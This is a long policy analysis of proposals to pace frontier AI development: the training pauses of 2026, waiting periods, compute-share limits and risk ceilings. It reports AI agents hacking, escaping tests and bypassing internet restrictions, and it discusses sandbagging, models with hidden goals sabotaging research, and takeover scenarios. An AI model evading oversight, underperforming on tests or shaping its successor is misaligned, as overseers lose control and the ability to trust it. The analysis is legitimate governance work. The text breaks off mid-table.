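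Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, though he gives no figures for the thresholds. Capability thresholds would cover every source of improvement in the table if the tests were good enough. They also depend more heavily than compute caps do on tests of models that already exist.

### The pauses of 2026

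OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training in 2026, which offers a limited test of what a training rule might do. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the training of one of the models involved, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. In August, the company announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. As described, neither August measure stopped pretraining. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

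Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents came to light in late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward, and halted external tests of hacking ability. Other training continued. Anthropic finished Model 3 in August to September, according to METR, and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

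Both companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and halts the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing. He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

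OpenAI's new controls did not prevent a further incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" for its most capable models. This was the only one of the pauses that also restricted the use of finished models. Its scope is unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could continue, because a model needs no tools to learn to predict text. The pause did not cover work on less capable models. Altman and Brockman later said that it had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, but the company still released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months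 after the incident.

Anthropic's delay in November was the first of these measures aimed at pretraining. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, he said Anthropic would postpone the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, to give it time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

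Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued during the pretraining delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. That transfer may slow capability research more than the delay does, because it leaves fewer people to run experiments. Product releases also continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, and that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed in October a pretraining delay of more than a month. Anthropic is outsiders' only source for the original start date.

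Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both can be right, because a company can lose six weeks on one product while losing very little research time. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, six more weeks of research make the delayed training run equivalent to one with about 13% more operations. Lifland expects that requiring a 14-day wait before each new model is used for capability research would cause a longer delay than the six-week postponement, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation.

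## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve future models until a set time has passed. This restricts only one kind of internal deployment, and the company may still train a model of any strength and release it at any time. Once the company finishes Model A, its staff may use it the next day to draft contracts or serve customers, but its engineers must write Model B's code with an older model until the waiting period ends.

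Amodei included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among the five principles for legislation in his essay of 30 November 2026. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or makes the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the other, a future model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should do it. He proposes the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between these extremes.

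The aim is to prevent runaway acceleration while ordinary progress continues. In a comment that appears in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

### From 14 days to nine months

Anthropic has adopted the shortest wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei considers even a limited delay enough to keep a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not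 permanent commitments.

Amodei suggests that legislation start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and only to companies at or near the frontier.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes the longest wait. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after they finished training a model before using it for AI research. A variant replaces the wait with a ceiling on the ECI score of any model used for AI research. The ceiling could rise over time or stay fixed, but AI Futures Project thinks a fixed ceiling would have to be fairly high for a single country to sustain it.

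| Version | Wait | Models it covers | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | New Anthropic models that advance the frontier | Research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models |
| AI Futures Project | About nine months | All models | Conducting or assisting AI research and development |
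| AI Futures Project's variant | None | Models above an ECI ceiling | Conducting or assisting AI research and development |

A waiting period corresponds to the minimum interval in an increment limit, and the ECI ceiling to the cap, but both apply to the models that do research rather than the models on sale. A waiting period alone does not limit the size of each step.

The nine-month wait is much simpler to apply than the ceiling because it requires only a date. The ceiling depends on the ECI's uncertain and shifting scores, and it gives companies a reason to make their models underperform in tests (sandbagging). AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging by training a model further on AI research tasks to bring out its hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs of it. The 14-day rule and the proposed law also need a measure of capability,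 because somebody has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" or is "significantly" better.

How much a waiting period delays research also depends on when it starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, so it can test the model during the wait. Suppose a company would already spend ten days on safety tests before giving Model A to its researchers. A 14-day wait would then delay their work by four days, and a 75-day wait by 65.

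### How a wait changes the feedback loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the key to explosive growth is generation time, the time one turn of the loop in which AI improves AI takes. A period of super-exponential progress, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, would probably end once generation time could not get any shorter. A waiting period sets a legal minimum for generation time. Even if training were instant, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, about six with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and four every three years with a nine-month wait.

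An illustrative model shows the effect. Let C be the ECI points that a company has gained since the rule began, t the time in years and W the wait in years. Suppose that the company was gaining 15 points a year, and that each 15-point improvement in the model its researchers use doubles the speed of research:

dC/dt = 15 × 2^(C(t − W)/15)

Here C(t − W) is the score of the newest model the researchers may use. Before the rule began, C = 15t, so a model from a year before the start has a score of −15.

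With no wait, the equation has an exact solution, C = −15 log₂(1 − t ln 2), which becomes infinite after 1.44 years. No real score can become infinite, so the assumptions must fail before then. With any wait, however short, the pace on a given day depends on a finite score from an earlier day, so C stays finite at every date, though it can still become very large.

| Wait | Pace on the first day (points a year) | Gain after 1 year | Pace after 1 year (points a year) | Gain after 18 months |
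|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 | 49 | Infinite before this date |
| 14 days | 14.6 | 24 | 42 | About 70 |
| 75 days | 13 | 19 | 28 | 39 |
| Nine months | 8.9 | 13 | 17 | 22 |

Growth can be finite and still be unsafe. The 14-day wait prevents the mathematical explosion, but the company still gains about 24 points in the first year and roughly twice as many in the next six months. Over the first year, it falls only about two weeks behind a company with no wait. The 75-day wait, in the middle of Amodei's range, puts it about two months behind in the first year. With a nine-month wait, the company needs 18 months to gain 22 points, instead of about 11 months. The longest wait also reduces the pace most on the first day, because researchers have to go back to a model from nine months earlier.

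The same mathematical model can represent the ECI ceiling. If the law lets researchers use nothing better than the model they had when the rule began, progress doesn't accelerate. It stays at 15 points a year, so the company gains 15 points in the first year and about 22 in 18 months. If the ceiling rises by 10 points a year, the company gains about 19 points in the first year and about 32 in 18 months. Progress then accelerates, but the law controls how quickly.

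These figures overstate what a wait would achieve. The equation sets no limit on computing power, so the company with no wait accelerates much faster than a real company could. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists several possible bottlenecks: expensive experiments, the need to retrain each new model from scratch, and diminishing returns as good ideas become harder to find. But it treats none of them as decisive and argues that dramatically faster progress is possible despite them all.

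The equation also leaves out research that people would do with or without AI. METR's estimates imply that AI made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026. By that figure, a total ban on AI help would have cut the company's pace by about 40%. Under the equation, a nine-month wait alone cuts the pace by that much on the first day. This overstates the effect, because models from nine months earlier were already useful.

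Companies could also save up work. During the wait, engineers could design experiments and collect problems that older models had failed to solve, then give them all to Model A on the day it became available. Progress would come in bursts, and the company would recover some of the lost time.

The results also depend on how strongly better models speed up research. If doubling research speed took 30 points instead of 15, a nine-month wait would set the company back about 5 points in the first year instead of 13. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because a wait has its largest effect if better models speed up research a lot, which is also when the danger is greatest. People who doubt that this will happen should expect the rule to change little, so they can accept it more easily.

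AI Futures Project's own modelling compares the nine-month wait with rules that reserve most of a company's computing power for customers and safety research. It projects faster progress under the wait at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, probably because the model researchers can use falls further behind the newest one as progress speeds up. A nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the newest when progress is 15 points a year, and more than 22 points behind when it is 30.

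This pattern suits a rule meant to restrain the later, more dangerous stages, but AI Futures Project ranks the wait below a well-run limit on measured risk, which could save more of the delay for those stages. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time companies reach "Automated Coder", when they would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about how much strict pacing would help before then.

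### When the public gets a model first

AI Futures Project expects its nine-month wait to produce a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets a model before the company's own researchers may use it for AI research. A company that can't yet use Model A to build Model B has more reason to sell Model A.

Whether the public gets a model before the company's own AI researchers depends on how long the company takes to release it. If the company releases Model A four months after training, a nine-month wait means the public gets it five months before the researchers do. With a 75-day wait, the researchers get it about six weeks before the public, and with a 14-day wait, about three and a half months before. Known release delays have ranged from roughly two to nine months, so the nine-month wait would usually put the public first, the 60-to-90-day wait would do so only occasionally,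 and the 14-day wait almost never would.

The gap is negative only for AI research. The company's lawyers, salespeople and security staff could use Model A from the first day, so the company's best internal model could still be far ahead of anything on sale.

The group thinks the reversed order, which it also recommended in *Beware delaying public deployment*, would help society respond. If customers found that Model A concealed mistakes in its code, engineers would know this before they let it write code for Model B. Independent researchers could also study Model A, and officials could see what it can do, before it influenced a stronger successor.

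A waiting period does not require a company to release a model. A company could keep Model A off the market for nine months and then use it to develop Model B, and the public would have learned nothing. Anthropic's current policy may well have that result, because the company paused general releases of new frontier models when it adopted the 14-day wait. Unless it lifts that pause quickly, its researchers will be able to use its next frontier model before the public can. A rule meant to give the public access first would have to require some form of release, or at least outside access, before research use.

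### Where capabilities research begins

The proposals use different tests to decide which research they cover. Anthropic's rule depends on the aim of the work, Amodei's proposed law on whether the work makes future models more capable, and the AI Futures proposal on whether the activity counts as AI research and development. They would probably treat the following cases differently.

| What happens during the wait | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law | Nine-month rule |
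|---|---|---|---|
| Model A designs a better way to train Model B | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Model A speeds up chip code for customers, and engineers later use the code in training | Probably allowed | Forbidden if it makes Model B more capable | Unclear |
| Model A checks a new training method for safety | Allowed | Allowed unless it makes Model B more capable | Allowed only with an exemption |
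| Model A's answers to customers become training data for Model B | Unclear | Forbidden if they make Model B more capable | Unclear |
| A rival's week-old public model writes Model B's code | Allowed | Probably forbidden for frontier companies | Forbidden |

A rule based on aims is easy to state, but a company can evade it by describing almost any engineering work as an improvement for customers. A rule based on effects covers more, but nobody may know the effects until Model B exists. The nine-month rule avoids both problems because it depends on what the model is doing. An auditor would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was conducting or assisting AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks is feasible after some trial and error. "Assisting" could still cover trivial help, such as correcting the grammar of a researcher's email, so the rule would need a list of permitted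 office tasks.

The exemption for safety work is the hardest part to draft because safety work can also help to build the next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, which could also make them more capable. Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly for security, and Claude is speeding up that work. The new software might later help to run experiments for the next model. The company also assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. If Model A carried out that assessment and suggested a correction, its safety research would also help to build Model B.

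AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own work than the regulator would, and most projects probably mix the two. AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the rule, but would drop the exemptions if they made it too complicated or too easy to game.

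Alternatively, AI Futures Project would let companies do safety research only on computers set aside for it, and would require them to publish the code and results. A company that secretly pursued capabilities research there would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But if a company had to publish everything, it might keep its best production code out of the experiments, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The proposal would therefore let companies withhold approved details, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further secrecy case by case, but the auditors would make sure the company published any advance in capabilities.

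The safety exemption also conflicts with one of the main reasons for a wait. AI Futures Project values the nine-month rule partly because it delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or align the next model to itself instead of to people. But if Model A had hidden goals, and researchers used it to design Model B's alignment training or to monitor Model B for bad behaviour, it could do great harm without working on capabilities.

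Dropping the exemption would remove that risk but deprive safety researchers of their best tool. A compromise could let them study and test Model A from the first day but allow only older models to design the safeguards for Model B. Researchers would then have the access they need to find Model A's faults without letting it supervise its successor.

### Updates, training data and rivals' models

Companies change their models constantly, so a rule has to say which changes start a waiting period. If only significant improvements start one, a company could make five updates of 3 points each and gain 15 points without waiting. To prevent this, the rule could compare each update with the best model that has completed its wait, instead of with the previous update.

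The choice of capability measure matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic's Model 2 was a small step on the company's general index but a much larger one in AI research. A law that defined "significantly greater capabilities" by the general index might therefore let researchers use Model 2 immediately, even though waiting periods are meant for models like it.

If every update restarts the waiting period, a company that fine-tunes its model each week might never be allowed to use its current version for research. But it could keep a dated copy of each version and use the newest copy that had completed its wait, losing only the latest changes. Researchers could also keep giving an old copy better tools and more time to reason, which would make it more useful even though its weights stayed the same.

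Anthropic counts its 14-day wait from the end of training, but post-training can last for months, and an unfinished version may already write excellent code. If the rule doesn't cover unfinished versions, a company could use one for research until training ended and the wait began. A safer rule would forbid research use from the start of training and count the wait from the last change to the weights.

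Companies could also get around a waiting period through training data. During the wait, Model A could answer millions of customers' questions, and engineers could train Model B to imitate the best answers. Model A would then have helped build Model B without doing any research. AI Futures Project addresses a similar problem in its plan to reserve computing power for customers. Under that plan, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or any other records kept from serving customers. A waiting period would need the same bans, and they should last longer than the wait. Otherwise, a company could store the answers and train on them as soon as the wait ended.

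These bans could hinder safety work. Companies learn about a model's faults partly from records of its use, and engineers might need to train on some of those records to correct dangerous behaviour. An exception for safety would raise the same boundary problem as before.

Rivals' models matter more when companies release quickly. Suppose two companies each promise not to use their own new models for research, but both sell them to the public. Each could buy access to the other's model and use it to write code for its next one. Anthropic's rule does not prevent this because it covers only Anthropic's models, but the nine-month rule does because it is based on a model's age, regardless of who built it.

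Amodei's proposed law would leave a different loophole if it covered only companies at or near the frontier. A small contractor could use Model A for AI research on the day of its release and sell the resulting algorithms to a frontier company. The law could forbid frontier companies to buy such work, but they could still read the contractor's published papers. Foreign companies could also use the public model unless its developer refused them access. With a negative internal-public gap, almost anyone except the developer might therefore be able to use its best model for AI research for several months. Few outsiders have enough chips to run large experiments, which would limit the effect.

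### The dispute over 14 days

Häggström calculates how much time Anthropic's rule could gain. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI from seizing control, and that the company would make no progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic, since that point might come sooner and research would continue during the waits.

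On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months, and waits of nine months would gain four and a half years. Häggström objects that Amodei supports a longer wait in law but will not adopt one unless competitors do. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Amodei supports a law partly because he believes one company cannot slow the whole industry for long. A 14-day wait at least lets Anthropic learn which tasks are hard to classify before a longer wait makes those classifications matter more.

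To learn from the experiment, though, the company has to keep records. Tech Trenches observes that in his essay, Amodei says an evaluator could judge the line between capabilities and safety work, but does not say that anyone checks that the 14-day wait is observed, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. Its author, who runs AI coding agents every day, recalls that one twice ignored a prohibition written in capitals. He distinguishes rules, which an agent can disregard, from software controls, which it can't. Anthropic could apply the same distinction by blocking a new model's access to its training systems for 14 days and recording every exception. Tech Trenches also says the essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee for the proposed speed limit law.

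Tech Trenches also doubts that the acceleration is as general as the case for a speed limit implies. Its author accepts that Anthropic's models improved faster on well-specified tasks, but says that as a customer he spent much of the year avoiding the newest model because it followed instructions less reliably. His experience is compatible with METR's finding, since a model can speed up research whose results are easy to check and still frustrate a programmer working in an untidy codebase. This difference suggests that a regulator should set the length of a wait by a model's effect on AI research, not by benchmark scores or product quality.

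A long wait could also make some research less safe. If Model A is better aligned than its predecessors, a nine-month rule keeps researchers using a worse-behaved model. But the older model's faults are better known, and the company has had time to build safeguards against them, which favours the older model if the main fear is an undiscovered fault in the new one. An agency could be allowed to shorten the wait when a new model corrects a serious known fault, but companies would then have a reason to claim such a correction for every new model.

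## Limits on computing power, compulsory outside access and risk ceilings

Enforcing a waiting period requires knowing which model did a piece of research. A limit on computing power avoids this requirement because it restricts how many chips a company may use to make its models more capable, whichever models help with the work. It also covers the small experiments that a ceiling on the size of each training run misses.

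*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains why those experiments matter. If a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep finding better methods that the company can't yet use, creating a "software overhang". The company could apply all of these methods at once when its next run begins, causing a sudden jump in capability, or someone could steal them first. A limit on research computing slows the discovery of such methods.

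### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed that frontier companies devote minimum shares of their computing power to outside customers and to safety research that they publish. In its example, the minimums are 70% and 25%, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that carry them out.

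*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates how a company might divide its computing power today, with 64% going to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. For a company with 1 million chips, that would be 640,000 and 190,000 chips. Under the August shares, customers would get at least 700,000 chips and published safety research 250,000. Capabilities research would keep no more than 50,000, a cut of over 90%. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also produce capability gains worth another 5% of the company's chips, so the company would progress as if it had 100,000 chips for capabilities research.

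Real companies are also far from these shares. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's public filing that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38% of its spending on computing power. To reach 70%, Anthropic would have to at least roughly double that share. Anthropic states in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but warns that it might end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

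A shortage of customers would tighten the limit. If the company with 1 million chips had customers for only 600,000, it could run about 857,000 without the customers' share falling below 70%. Capabilities research would get 43,000, and 143,000 chips would stand idle. The company would have a strong reason to cut its prices. However, the rule does not restrict which models customers get, so the company could serve them old models and keep its best one in-house.

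As with safety research during a waiting period, publication would spare regulators from separating safety work from capabilities work, because competitors could read any discovery. AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it towards 25% once the publication rules seemed to produce safety research without much progress in capabilities. Companies could also donate the computing power to outside safety organisations.

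Larsen and Dean's version, published in November, relies on classification instead. It would cap capabilities research at, for example, 15 or 20% of computing power, and count any work that makes models more capable toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer. With this broad definition, auditors don't have to decide a project's main purpose, but it also discourages some useful safety research, because a project that improves both safety and capabilities counts against the company's limited allowance.

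AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. One commenter on the group's proposal objected that no federal statute mentions shares of computing power, and estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A serious incident could speed up Congress, but officials would still need time to define "outside customer" and train auditors.

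### A 100% customer share as a pause

If the minimum customer share rises to 100%, every chip must either serve customers or stand idle. The company then has no chips for capabilities research, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and tests of new methods. The law can therefore impose a pause without defining a training run. This pause would go further than those of 2026, during which some training or research continued.

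AI Futures Project suggests this as a temporary first step because it is relatively simple to enforce. However, it would stop safety research that needs the company's own chips. The group would like to exempt that research, but an exemption would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety work from capabilities work. Staff could still learn from how released models behave.

The group names several ways around the pause. A company could generate a large store of training data before the pause and use it afterwards. It could also train on records of customers' conversations once training resumed. An outside firm could buy access to the model, use it to produce data or attempt reinforcement learning tasks, and sell the graded results back to the company. The bans on training data that a waiting period needs would also block the last two methods.

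Engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. This would help customers during the pause, but it would also speed up research afterwards, because reinforcement learning and research agents both depend heavily on inference. No ban on data would prevent this. All these leaks matter more under the 70% rule, because the company could immediately use the data and efficiency gains on the chips it still has.

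### Why a fixed share loses force

A limit set as a fixed share of a company's chips allows more chips as the company's total grows. If the company in the example doubled its computing power every six months, its 5% allowance would reach 640,000 chips, the number it used before the limit, in about 22 months.

Gan's model can be used to estimate where the delay would fall between Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a period that AI Futures Project assumes would last 18 months at full speed. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, computing power doubles every six months, and the AI models at the end of the period make research ten times as fast as those at the start. The table applies these assumptions to a company that cuts capabilities research from 50% of its computing power to an effective 10%.

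| Part of the capability gain | At full speed | With an effective 10% share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.1 months | 24.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Second half | 2.9 months | 3.7 months | 0.8 months |
| Whole period | 18 months | 28.2 months | 10.2 months |

More than nine-tenths of the delay falls in the first half. By month 24, the company has 16 times its original computing power, so a tenth of that is over three times what research used at the start. The much stronger models also speed up the work. AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own plan, because it thinks extra time is most valuable late in this period, when the risks are greater and better AI can help with safety research.

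The real delay could be longer. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* notes that its model favours the company with less computing power, because it assumes that researchers never have to start again from scratch. A new design might require that, and it would take far longer with fewer chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their own 15% cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay the explosive phase of progress by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to spend the year preparing a more durable system.

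AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the shares according to measured capability. Auditors would test companies' internal models on an index such as the ECI, ideally with some private benchmarks, and the government would tighten the shares if progress were too fast. This would turn a limit on computing power into an increment limit that covers unreleased models. Suppose the target is 5 points every six months, and a company gains 7 with 50,000 research chips. If research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of chips, the government must cut the company's allowance to about 25,500 chips to meet the target. If the company has meanwhile doubled its total to 2 million chips, its share must fall from 5% to about 1.3%.

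A legislator could instead cap the number of chips at a level that would not rise as the company grew. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on computing for internal research and a progressive tax below it. The tax would discourage a company from using its full allowance on experiments of little value. A cap on chips alone would still need revision as chips and research methods improved.

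Others would raise the share of compute spent on safety as models become more capable. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) starts from the strongest public model's score of 169 and assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, which would make models at 205 about 150 times as dangerous. ptd acknowledges that this assumption is heavily simplified, and calls a 25% share at that level "obviously, not enough". ptd wants a modest commitment that companies might accept before a stricter one becomes necessary.

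Gan also asks whether the chips for extra safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking them from customers keeps new models on schedule, while taking them from capabilities research delays the models and gives safety researchers more time to prepare. In Gan's model, capabilities research is the better source once it uses more than about 64% of computing power, because customers then lose less for each unit of risk removed. Gan thinks Anthropic is above that level, with at least 73% of its spending going to things other than serving paying customers. But some of that spending may support free users or safety research, and the upper estimate of 38% for paying customers leaves only 62% for everything else. The filing therefore doesn't establish whether Anthropic is above the 64% level.

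### Serving in-house models to rivals

A different proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company that uses a model in-house to serve the same model to researchers at rival companies. This would remove much of the competitive advantage of automating AI research in private. The proposal sets no limit on training, research or computing power.

Suppose Company A has the best coding model and Company B has the best scientific data. Without the access rule, A's researchers could use their coding model to build a better scientific model than B's. The rule lets B use the same coding model with its own data, which it doesn't have to share. Because A's spending on the coding model would then help B to win, each company has a reason to let others build the best research models and to spend its own money elsewhere. This could slow the automation of AI research without requiring a regulator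 to judge whether any model is safe.

The effect of compulsory outside access depends on how much of a model's value comes from keeping it private. Suppose a research model costs 10 units to build and speeds up its owner's work by an amount worth 15, of which 12 come from being ahead of rivals. Without the rule, the owner would build it. With the rule, the 12 units disappear and the remaining 3 don't cover the cost. But if the owner could also earn 9 units by selling the model to customers, it would still build the model. Coding models already earn their developers a great deal of money, so the rule might change their plans less than its supporters hope.

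Compulsory outside access would probably speed up progress at first. If the leader's in-house model makes research 1.7 times as fast, and two rivals have models that make it 1.3 times as fast, access to the leader's model would immediately let both rivals work about 30% faster. The leader would get no faster but would lose its lead, and having more companies near the frontier could make any later slowdown harder to agree on. The rule would slow progress only when companies decided to invest less in the next generation. The early speed-up is a serious objection for anyone who thinks dangerous models are one or two generations away.

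The risk of theft and misuse depends on how the company provides access. Rivals would use the model through an online service, without receiving its weights. They could still train their own models on its answers (distillation), and every new account would give hackers another way in. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that oversight of in-house models must still protect them from rival companies, hackers and foreign adversaries. The rule would deliberately give up part of the protection from rivals. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that a leak of the weights would greatly accelerate covert projects and raise the risk of misuse.

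Internal models may also lack the safeguards of public ones. A company could add safeguards before it served a model to rivals, but it could then use safety as a pretext for giving them a weaker version. It could also charge prohibitive prices or describe months of in-house use as testing. The law would have to require equal capability at a reasonable price and define when internal use begins. It would also have to specify which companies qualify for access, because otherwise a spy could set up a small AI company to obtain the models.

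Greater openness can make it harder for competing companies to agree to stop a race. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a game-theory result in which companies with moderate trust in one another might agree to stop early. If they can detect more quickly whether a rival has stopped, each may prefer to wait for the other to go first, and the agreement fails. Stopping becomes stable again only if detection is faster still. Access to rivals' in-house models would give companies better information about one another's progress, but perhaps not quickly enough to avoid this problem.

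The best argument for the rule may be that outsiders could find faults. Under it, safety teams at other companies could have tested the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and might have noticed dangerous behaviour that OpenAI missed. *Model access for third parties* argues for giving outside safety researchers and auditors the same access as a company's staff. It expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months, and suggests that insiders' resulting advantage in research productivity could grow from 2 times to 60 times as AI improves.

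Giving access only to safety researchers would be much less likely to speed up rivals. But the company would keep its private gain from using the model, so this access would do little to slow internal development. A legislator could adopt it as a safety measure without expecting it to work as an increment limit.

### The monthly risk ceiling

AI Futures Project's preferred design would limit risk directly. Embedded evaluators would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, including internal work, over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

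The group derives this figure from an example in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover over 18 months. It supposes that good regulation could reduce the chance to about 40%. With three frontier companies, there are 3 × 18 = 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk and no takeover has happened before it, the total is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

This is close to the target, but regulation is also meant to make the period longer. If companies took 30 months and stayed at the ceiling throughout, the total risk over 90 company-months would be about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company's average risk would have to fall to about 0.6% a month. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, or it permits more risk the longer development lasts. The group would also vary the ceiling over time, because it expects the early months to be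 safer than the later ones.

Even 1% is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. The group compares it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If the 1% is spread evenly over a month, the hourly risk is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an AI failure of the kind the ceiling covers would be far worse than an air crash.

The group still considers a risk ceiling the best design in principle, because it rewards any measure that reduces danger. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, a risk ceiling would give the company a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem, while a limit on computing power would only slow the work. The company could also reduce risk by using safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, or by paying for better monitoring. With strong evidence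 of safety, it could move faster and save time for more dangerous stages.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a regulator who uses fixed shares can predict the dates of new models fairly well, but not the level of risk. A ceiling sets the level of risk, but the regulator can't predict the delay because nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger.

In Gan's example, safety research must halve the final model's risk almost six times to bring it below the ceiling. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about three months, and the whole task would take at least 17 months. With a maximum delay of one year, the company has 30 months in total. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the task would take 34 months, and the company could not meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. Gan bases the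 scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it shows how the limits interact but does not predict the actual risk.

The same flexibility makes the ceiling the easiest of these designs to corrupt. Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2%. The average is just under 1.1%, so the company must reduce its risk. If it persuades the third assessor to lower the estimate to 1.7%, the average falls just below 1% and the company may continue, even though its models haven't changed. Nobody could easily prove that the new estimate was biased.

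Conversely, a government could use high risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power apply the same percentage to everyone, so favouritism is easier to detect. AI Futures Project also worries that competent assessors may not exist, and notes that METR's risk report does not give the kind of numerical estimate the risk ceiling needs. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A late definition, such as the deaths of a billion people, is clear but useless for prevention. It is harder to agree on an earlier, more useful definition, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off a data centre.

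Monthly estimates could also miss slower dangers. A company might keep its current models under control without doing the long-term alignment research that later models will require. Its released models could help competitors advance, and assessors might not count that as part of the company's own risk.

### Which stages each design slows

| Design | What it restrains | Where it has most effect |
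|---|---|---|
| 100% customer share | Training and all research that needs chips | The level companies have reached when it begins |
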